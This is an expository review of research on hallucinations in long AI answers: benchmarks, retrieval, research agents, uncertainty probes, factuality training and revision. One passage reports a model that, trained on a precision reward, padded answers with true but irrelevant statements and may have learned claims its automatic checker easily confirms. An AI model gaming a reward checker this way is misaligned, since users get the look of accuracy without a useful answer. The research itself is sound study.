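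In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study by Juraj Vladika and colleagues on outdated medical knowledge as further evidence that longer answers contain more factual errors. But longer answers would contain more errors even if the error rate stayed constant.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues built a benchmark, SciFactCheck, to compare three kinds of error. It has 2,500 prompts, 500 in each of five fields from engineering to the humanities. Each prompt asks for a 200-word paragraph on a scientific concept, and a second prompt asks for supporting references. The team fixed the length to keep the number of claims similar, so the results can't show whether errors grow with length. The number of claims still varied, from an average of 14 per paragraph for one model to 30 for another. Models that made more claims did not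 have clearly lower scores for support, but they also differed in many other ways.

The researchers measured each kind of error separately:

- For unverifiable claims, they used two checkers. One compared claims with the full text of a review article or encyclopedia entry on the concept, and the other searched the web.
- For references, they looked up titles and DOIs in Crossref, a large database of publications. They scored the results with a version of F1@K in which the target was five valid references.
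- For overclaims, they had no direct test, so they measured how certain the wording sounded and how much probability the model had given to its own words.

Scores for the three kinds of error were largely uncorrelated across 15,000 paragraphs from six models. A paragraph with well-supported claims was no more likely to come with real references. Sonar, a Perplexity model that searches the web, scored best on references and lowest on both checks of its claims. Similarly, in HalluHard, search fixed many of GPT-5.2-thinking's references but left many of its claims unsupported. Sonar also made about 26 claims per paragraph, compared with about 21 for GPT-4o mini in paragraphs of similar length. More specific details may have given the checkers more to reject.

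The main purpose of SciFactCheck was to test models with extra training on scientific papers. Overall, these models did worse than the general models they were built from. Their median paragraph scored 0.63 on the comparison with review articles, compared with 0.67 for the general models, and 0.60 on the web check, compared with 0.65. References were worse in all seven pairs of models, but the results for claims were mixed. OpenScholar, which retrieves papers before it answers, did better than its base model on the web check. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the lower scores, including the loss of earlier knowledge during fine-tuning. Their comparison can't separate these causes because the models' developers used different data and methods.

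A pilot study showed how uncertain the scores for claims are. Two volunteers per field, each with at least a bachelor's degree in that field, judged 958 claims. They agreed on 72% of verdicts about whether the evidence supported a claim. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.30, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.57 in the life sciences and 0.06 in the humanities. The web-based checker agreed with people on 69% of claims, and the checker that used review articles agreed on 61%, which is barely better than chance. With this much noise, a study would need many claims to detect a change of a few points between short and long answers.

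The check on references was more reliable. It was correct for about 90% of the 115 references that an annotator examined by hand. Only 35 of the 115 existed, but that proportion isn't typical, because the references came from two small models, on topics chosen for their very high or low scores. Only six of the 115 included a DOI, so an audit limited to references with identifiers, like the one in *The Lancet*, could miss most invented references of this kind.

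### Overclaims

Overclaims may depend more on how much a model leaves out than on how much it writes. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion.

| Change | In the source | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
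| From a particular group to a general statement | After hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, patients on aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than those on enoxaparin | Enoxaparin prevents clots better than aspirin after hip or knee replacement |
| From past to present tense | Coffee did not cause significantly more early heartbeats | Coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats |
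| From description to advice | The results support a Mediterranean diet for heart patients | Heart patients should consider a Mediterranean diet |

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one conclusion of this kind. A simple request for a summary raised the number to 89 for Llama 3.3 70B, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek and 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies usually raised it further. DeepSeek's figure rose to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24. These models are now out of date, and the paper does not test later ones.

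The figures also include some mild cases. A change from "did not" to "does not" makes a claim broader, but the broader claim may be true, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified it. Other changes could affect treatment. In one trial, two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary omitted the doses and the duration and described the drug as an effective and safe option for this group, although the trial's conclusion had not mentioned safety.

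Experts avoid most of these changes when they summarize similar material. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with those that specialists wrote for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of the specialists' summaries of including a broad generalization. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

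The analysis did not include summary length as a factor. A longer summary has room to keep the dose, duration and type of patient, which should reduce overclaims. But it also states more conclusions, and the researchers counted a summary as overgeneralized if it contained even one broad conclusion. An experiment on length would therefore have to assess each conclusion separately.

Heavier compression may lead to more overclaims, judging by one comparison. ChatGPT-4o's odds of stating a broad conclusion were about 9 times those of the source when it summarized abstracts, and about 24 times when it summarized full articles. For DeepSeek, the ratios were about 3 and 41. The abstracts and articles were different texts, so something other than compression could explain the difference.

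SciFactCheck's measures of certainty don't settle the matter either. Models with scientific training used slightly more assertive language than general models, with a median score of 4.87 against 4.84 on a scale from 1 to 6, but gave lower probability to their own words. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that such models learn the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. However, the difference in wording is tiny, and confidence is a poor sign of an overclaim because correct statements, such as "The Sun is a star", can be just as confident.

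Even specialists find it hard to identify overclaims consistently. In the SciHal data, a second specialist reviewed about half of the claims because the first had disagreed with an automatic judge. When the first specialist had found a wrong number, the second agreed on 18 of 27 claims. The second agreed on 75 of the 295 claims that the first had labeled as misinterpretation, which includes overclaims, and on only 4 of the 105 labeled as missing a condition.

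## Whether remedies for short answers work on long ones

Researchers first developed many remedies for hallucination for questions with a single answer. A remedy works on these questions if the model gets more of them right or declines the ones it would have got wrong. In a long answer, a remedy can also lower the error rate by removing content, so a gain in accuracy means little unless we also measure how much information the reader has lost.

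| Remedy | On a single fact | On an answer with many claims |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Find one passage that contains the answer | Find and combine many passages, and cite the right one for each claim |
| Measuring uncertainty | Decline if repeated answers disagree | Estimate the uncertainty of every claim and cut the doubtful ones |
| Training | Reward the right answer | Reward accuracy, detail and relevance together |
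| Checking and revising | Compare one claim with the evidence | Check every claim, then rewrite without damaging the true ones |
| Brevity | Little left to cut | Lose true claims along with false ones |

### Retrieval when no single passage is enough

Retrieval gives the model outside text to answer from. With web search, models get nearly all of SimpleQA's questions right, because one passage can settle each of them. Any good page on Rayleigh scattering, for instance, gives the power of the wavelength that the scattering varies with. To review the evidence on a drug, however, the system has to find a dozen papers, combine their findings and cite the right paper for each claim, because no single passage contains the whole review.

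*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for writing long scientific answers. It draws on 45 million open-access papers, divided into passages of 250 words. For each question, it gathers a hundred or more candidate passages and uses a second model to pick the ten most relevant. A language model drafts an answer with citations, writes up to three comments on the draft, searches again if a comment identifies a gap, and revises. It then checks that the statements needing a citation have one that supports them.

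The main measure is citation F1, which combines two shares: how many of the statements that need support get it from their citations, and how many of the citations are relevant and necessary. It doesn't measure whether the statements are true. Asai and colleagues used three sets of questions that one paper can answer and four that need several papers. These are the average scores across each group:

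| System | One paper | Several papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval | 58 | 30 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 65 | 43 |
| OpenScholar with Llama 3.1 70B | 62 | 55 |
| OpenScholar with its own 8B model | 56 | 50 |

Ordinary retrieval loses about half its citation accuracy when the answer needs several papers, and the full system loses less. Answer length is probably not the main reason for these losses. On the three single-paper sets, GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval scored 54 on the one that asks for long answers, and 74 and 48 on the two that ask for a yes or no. It scored no higher than 36 on any set that needed several papers. The sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so this comparison is only suggestive.

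Giving the model more text doesn't solve the problem. The standard Llama 3.1 8B gave better answers with ten passages than with five, but got worse beyond ten, and its citation F1 eventually fell to about 10. The version Asai and colleagues trained for the task could handle twenty passages. Choosing the right passages mattered more. Without the second model's ranking, OpenScholar with GPT-4o fell from 39.5 to 22.9 in citation F1 on computer science questions.

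Retrieval removed invented references. Without it, 79% of the papers that GPT-4o cited in computer science and 95% of those in biomedicine did not exist, whereas OpenScholar's 8B model, with retrieval, cited no invented papers. As with GPT-5.2-thinking in HalluHard, the references were real but many claims still lacked proper support. Strict marking explains some of the low scores, because a sentence without a citation fails even if the next sentence cites the relevant paper. The models date from 2024, and Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes successors from the same institute, including one that searches in several steps.

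### Research agents

A research agent plans a search, reads the results, plans the next search and eventually writes a report. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tested six such agents with a benchmark called DeepHalluBench. To find difficult tasks, they ran two other agents on a larger pool and kept the 75 tasks that produced the most hallucination. They added 25 questions altered so that no correct answer exists. The results therefore show how agents perform on tasks chosen to be difficult, not in ordinary use, and only 13 of the 100 tasks are about science and technology.

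The researchers checked claims in the final reports and in the notes that the agents displayed while working. They called a claim fabricated if nothing the agent had retrieved supported it, and misattributed if the cited document didn't support it but another retrieved document did. A fabricated or misattributed claim can still be true.

| Agent | Fabricated | Misattributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
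| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% |

Four of the agents have almost the same failure total, but the mix of failures differs. Some of these failures are probably false alarms, since the checker was right on only 87.3% of claims in a standard scientific test. More searching would not have prevented the misattributions, because the agent already had a document that supported the claim.

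Zhan and colleagues suggest two main causes. The first is that agents neglect good evidence. They used documents from early searches much more than those from later ones, even when the later searches found more relevant material. They also seemed more likely to use information that many passages repeated. Among the most relevant groups of similar passages, agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. In medicine, an agent with this tendency could overlook the only trial of a drug in children because twenty other passages describe its effects in adults.

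The evidence for this preference is weak, however, because the researchers counted a group as used if the agent used any passage in it, which gives larger groups more chances to be counted. If agents ignored each passage 84% of the time, regardless of repetition, they would ignore both passages in a group of two about 70% of the time (0.84²). Group size alone could therefore explain the difference.

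The second suggested cause is error propagation. In the five agents whose plans were visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps relied on an earlier hallucinated claim. Zhan and colleagues also linked hallucinated claims when an earlier one implied a later one. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that began such chains occurred in the first third of the work. But the first error in a chain always precedes the others, so even if two linked errors fell at random points, the earlier one would be in the first third 56% of the time (1 − (2/3)²). Timing alone therefore doesn't show that early mistakes are especially harmful.

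A better model may not fix these problems. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the Salesforce agent, the measures of early-evidence use and late-stage propagation changed by less than one percentage point. They concluded that the agent's design matters more than the model, although this test covered only one agent and 20 tasks.

Half of the benchmark's tasks ask for a short answer and half for a report. The agents generally fabricated more on the short-answer tasks, but they misattributed more in the reports, which contain many more citations. The short-answer questions combine several exact conditions, so a single passage is unlikely to answer them, and half of them have no answer. Retrieval seems to work best when one passage is enough, which isn't always the case for short-answer questions.

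### Measuring uncertainty in one answer and in many claims

A model that is guessing often gives different answers when asked the same question again. Semantic entropy, a measure that Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to detect likely hallucinations. The model answers a question several times, and a program groups answers that mean the same thing. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then:

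H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Suppose a model is asked ten times when Rayleigh first made the case that air molecules make the sky blue. If it answers 1899 every time, in whatever words, the entropy is zero. If it answers 1899 five times, 1871 three times and 1881 twice, the entropy is about 1.03, so a system could decline to answer. The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently, because ten wrong answers of 1871 would also have an entropy of zero.

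Semantic entropy doesn't work on whole explanations. Two good accounts of why the sky is blue will include different facts, so the entropy would be high even if every claim were true. Instead, the system has to extract each claim, write a question that the claim answers, ask it several times and group the replies. For 40 claims and ten replies each, that means 400 extra answers. The questions also have to be narrow. "What did Rayleigh do in 1871?" has many correct answers, so the replies could vary even if the original claim were true.

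Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested a method that needs less computation. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on a language model's internal activity as it writes. At each token, a probe estimates the probability that the token belongs to an invented entity, such as a name, date or citation. The simplest version leaves the language model unchanged, while a stronger one, called LoRA, also makes small adjustments to it. To get training data, the researchers had models write long answers and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label the entities. They counted an entity as hallucinated if the search didn't support it, so some true details were labeled as hallucinated.

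The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on short trivia questions and on long answers to LongFact prompts. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a hallucinated entity a higher score than a supported one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns show the share of hallucinated entities that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones.

| Detector | AUC, short | AUC, long | Caught, short | Caught, long |
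|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 55% | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 86% | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.98 | 0.90 | 95% | 72% |

All three detectors did worse on long answers. Semantic entropy's AUC fell more with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.91 to 0.72. Labeling errors may account for part of the gap. When the researchers planted mistakes in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labeling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The study did not vary the length of the answers or compare early entities with late ones.

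Probes trained only on short answers transferred poorly to long ones. Their AUC there stayed about 0.10 below that of probes trained on long answers, however many short examples the researchers added. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. Training a detector on short answers therefore doesn't spare developers the expense of labeling long ones.

A detector of invented entities can also miss false statements about real ones. In the invented answer about the sky, Rayleigh and the 1871 paper are real, but the answer is wrong about what the paper showed. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit, although their labels sometimes covered whole phrases and so caught some of these errors. Content-grounding failures in science often concern what a real paper found, so the method is probably better suited to detecting invented references than unsupported claims.

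### Declining to answer and deleting claims

Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B when any token in its answer to a SimpleQA question looked too doubtful. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds improved its accuracy on the questions it attempted, but reducing hallucination meaningfully meant losing about half of its correct answers.

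The same rule would be useless for a long answer. If a probe wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, each independently of the others, an answer with 20 supported entities has only a 12% chance (0.9^20) of containing no false flags. So the system has to delete the doubtful parts instead of the whole answer. The next table shows what would happen to an answer with 100 entities if the LoRA probe kept the accuracy it had on long answers.

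| Hallucinated before | Hallucinated entities deleted | Supported entities deleted | Hallucinated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4 | 8.0 | 7.2% |
| 10% | 7.2 | 9.0 | 3.3% |
| 2% | 1.4 | 9.8 | 0.6% |

At a 20% error rate, the system removes nearly two errors for every correct detail it loses, but at 2% it removes only about one error for every seven correct details. Deletion therefore loses more correct details per error as models improve, unless detectors improve too. Detectors may also be less accurate on answers from better models. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on other models' answers, the probes did worse on answers from larger models, perhaps because those answers contained facts the detector's own model hadn't learned.

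Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, can set the threshold for deletion. Researchers take a set of answers in which people have marked every claim as true or false. For each answer, they find how strict the threshold must be for all the remaining claims to be true, then choose one strict enough for, say, 90% of the answers. If new questions resemble the old ones, about 90% or more of the trimmed answers should contain no false claims.

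Such a guarantee can remove most of a long answer. In the earlier example of facts exhaustion, a model had ten facts that it got right 99% of the time, ten at 95% and twenty at 85%. Suppose the model knows these probabilities exactly and its errors are independent. The ten claims at 99% have a 90.4% chance of all being true, and adding one claim at 95% lowers this to 86%. A 90% guarantee therefore keeps only ten of the forty claims. On average, 26.5 of the thirty deleted claims are true and 3.5 are false.

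| Standard | Claims kept | True claims deleted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance that the whole answer is true | 10 | 26.5 |
| 50% chance that the whole answer is true | 20 | 17 |
| Each claim at least 90% likely to be true | 20 | 17 |
| Each claim at least 80% likely to be true | 40 | 0 |

A 90% guarantee for a short answer requires only that its one claim have a 90% chance of being true. Guaranteeing that every claim in a long answer is true is easier if errors tend to occur together than if they are independent.

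DeepHalluBench shows that an agent can decline questions readily without being good at judging which ones have answers. Its short questions include 25 that have answers and 25 that don't. Salesforce's agent rejected 20 of the impossible questions but answered none of the answerable ones correctly. OpenAI's agent got seven right in each group, and Gemini's rejected none of the impossible questions. Each agent had two attempts, and Zhan and colleagues counted a question as correct if either succeeded.

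### Training models to be accurate at length

Developers can directly reward a correct answer to a short question. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a training method for questions that require several facts. The method rewards a correct final answer and each reasoning step that the evidence supports. For a long answer, the reward has to come from an automatic checker, and the model can learn to exploit the checker's gaps.

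Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a model rewarded only for factual precision can raise its score by writing less. If it is also rewarded for the number of supported facts, it can add true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes is. Its answer was that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details, followed by a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

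Their reward has three parts. If an answer contains T claims, of which F are supported, it is:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first part measures precision, the second measures detail, and in the third a language model judges whether the answer is better than the original model's. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and quality count. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and tested it without web search on six sets of prompts that call for long answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

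| What the reward included | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No factuality training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
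| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

One model had the best precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, so F1@K would have rated it highly, but it wrote the least useful answers. Chen and colleagues found that it had padded them with general statements that were true but less relevant.

The results show little drift towards short answers. With a reward for precision alone, the average number of claims fell from about 46 to 40, but more of them were supported. An earlier stage, which trained the model on its own most accurate answers, did reduce the number of supported claims by a quarter. Another method trained the model on pairs of more and less accurate answers. The researchers had to choose pairs of similar length because the more accurate answer was usually shorter. That method reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as their main model,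 but GPT-4o chose its answers over the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

The reward discourages guessing more than F1@K does. Without the detail term, adding a claim to an answer with 29 supported claims out of 40 raises the expected reward only if the new claim has more than about a 71% chance of being supported. Putting more weight on detail (λ = 0.1) lowers that threshold to about 62%. With F1@K, the threshold stays at or below 50% until the answer reaches the target of K supported claims.

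*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts prepared in advance with a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. The penalty discourages padding, but setting it too high could also discourage useful detail.

Chen and colleagues' training roughly halved the number of unsupported claims without reducing the number of supported ones, so factuality training can work on long answers. But nearly a third of the main model's claims were still unsupported, and no humans checked the results. Training and testing also used two versions of the same checker, VeriScore, so the model may have learned to make claims that this checker can easily confirm. This would be a particular problem in science, where search snippets often fail to confirm true details. The prompts covered general subjects. In SciFactCheck, models generally became less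 accurate after training on scientific text, so such training is no substitute for a factuality reward.

VeriScore was also originally too slow for training on thousands of answers, because it took about two minutes to check each one. Chen and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel, but the checker alone needed 32 high-end graphics processors.

### Checking an answer and revising it

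A system can also correct an answer after writing it. FactCorrector, a method from Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, first checks each claim in the answer. It then gives a language model the original answer, a list of the false and unverified claims, and the evidence against the false ones. The model corrects the false claims and removes the unverified ones. FactCorrector repeats these steps until the answer reaches a chosen level of precision or stops improving.

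The main test used 200 explanatory answers to everyday questions. Half of the full dataset comes from a Reddit forum, and a language model wrote the other half with deliberate errors. The table compares FactCorrector with a simple alternative where the same language model corrects the answer without looking anything up.

| Model | Precision before | Corrected from memory | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|
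| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 95% | 97% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70% | 91% | 93% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 74% | 94% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62% | 72% | 84% |

On average, correction from memory raised precision by 17 percentage points and FactCorrector raised it by 21, so most of the improvement required no evidence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen similar Reddit discussions in training, which would make memory unusually useful here. Each model also served as its own judge, so scores for the same original answers range from 62% to 78%, and the scoring may favour corrections that suit the judge. On history answers that were already about 89% accurate or better, FactCorrector made almost no difference, and correction from memory often made them worse.

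A small study with human reviewers shows that revision can lose correct claims while fixing incorrect ones. The 30 answers averaged 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the incorrect claims, but it fully preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones and lost another 27.7% entirely. It therefore fixed about 1.6 errors per answer and lost about 1.2 correct claims. Factual precision barely reflects this loss because it doesn't count omissions.

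Revision can change the meaning of a true claim even when it is the only claim being revised. In another test, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave FactCorrector 100 true claims that needed no correction, from a dataset that pairs each claim with both supporting and conflicting evidence. As rated by a judging model, the claims kept their meaning in 87% of cases with Mixtral, 78% with Granite and 60% with Llama. Revising a long answer exposes every true claim in it to this kind of risk.

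Checking each claim also takes more computation as answers get longer. FactCorrector compares every claim with every passage it retrieves, because evidence for one claim may also bear on another. If it retrieves three passages per claim, an answer with one claim needs three comparisons. An answer with 40 claims has 120 passages and needs 4,800 comparisons, or 120 per claim, in each round. Doubling the length of the answer quadruples the total. The researchers also trained a model to make the corrections in one step, which takes far less computation, but it improved precision less in every case. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, its relative gain was less than a quarter of FactCorrector's.

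OpenScholar's revision loop also had mixed effects. On computer science questions, removing the model's comments on its own draft lowered citation F1 from 39.5 to 31.0 for the GPT-4o version but raised it from 47.9 to 50.2 for the 8B version. When Asai and colleagues prepared training data, a judging model rated the first draft higher than the revised answer about 20% of the time, because revision had introduced repetition or changed too much.

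### Asking for shorter answers

Shorter answers contain fewer errors, but they also leave out many true claims. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o's biographies were 94.5% accurate at 100 words and 90.5% accurate at 500. If the number of claims is proportional to length, asking for 100 words instead of 500 removes 88% of the false claims and 79% of the true ones. A fairly weak detector could be more selective. The LoRA probe would remove 72% of the errors but only 10% of the supported details.

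Brevity can also make a model less accurate when the question itself contains a mistake. The AI testing company Giskard compared ordinary instructions with requests for concise answers. In its own report, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard found that resistance to hallucination fell by up to 20% when models had to be brief. The accompanying paper, *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), reports that the change was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models tested.

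The researchers took many of the questions from satirical websites and misleading forum posts. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party wins an election. A model that accepts the premise may answer Italy and invent a secret agreement. Dora argues that brevity has an effect because a good rebuttal needs space to identify the false assumption, explain the error and give the correct information.

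This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a rebuttal can be very short. If someone asks why air scatters violet light less than blue, "It doesn't; it scatters violet more" is brief and correct. The model may instead take an instruction such as "Answer this question in a few words" as a sign that the question has a simple answer, which would make it less likely to challenge the question. Giskard could test these explanations separately by asking for a brief answer and explicitly inviting the model to correct mistakes in the question.

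Giskard measured whether a model rejected one false premise, while Zhao and colleagues measured the share of supported claims in answers to sound requests, so their findings don't contradict each other. Giskard also varied the instruction and did not report how accuracy changed with the actual length of the answers. A scientific question can combine both problems, for example by assuming that a drug works and asking for a summary of the trials. A short answer would have fewer obscure details to get wrong, but might be more likely to accept the assumption.

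Developers could also let the model write a full answer and then condense it. OpenScholar with GPT-4o wrote answers 2.4 times as long as experts' answers. For 50 questions, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o condense OpenScholar's answers to an average of 333 words, about the length of the experts' answers. Other experts rated the condensed answers at least as highly as the human-written ones in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers in the main test. These experts typically spent about five minutes per comparison, so their ratings reflect usefulness more than accuracy. In many of their comments, they asked for more detail in the condensed answers.
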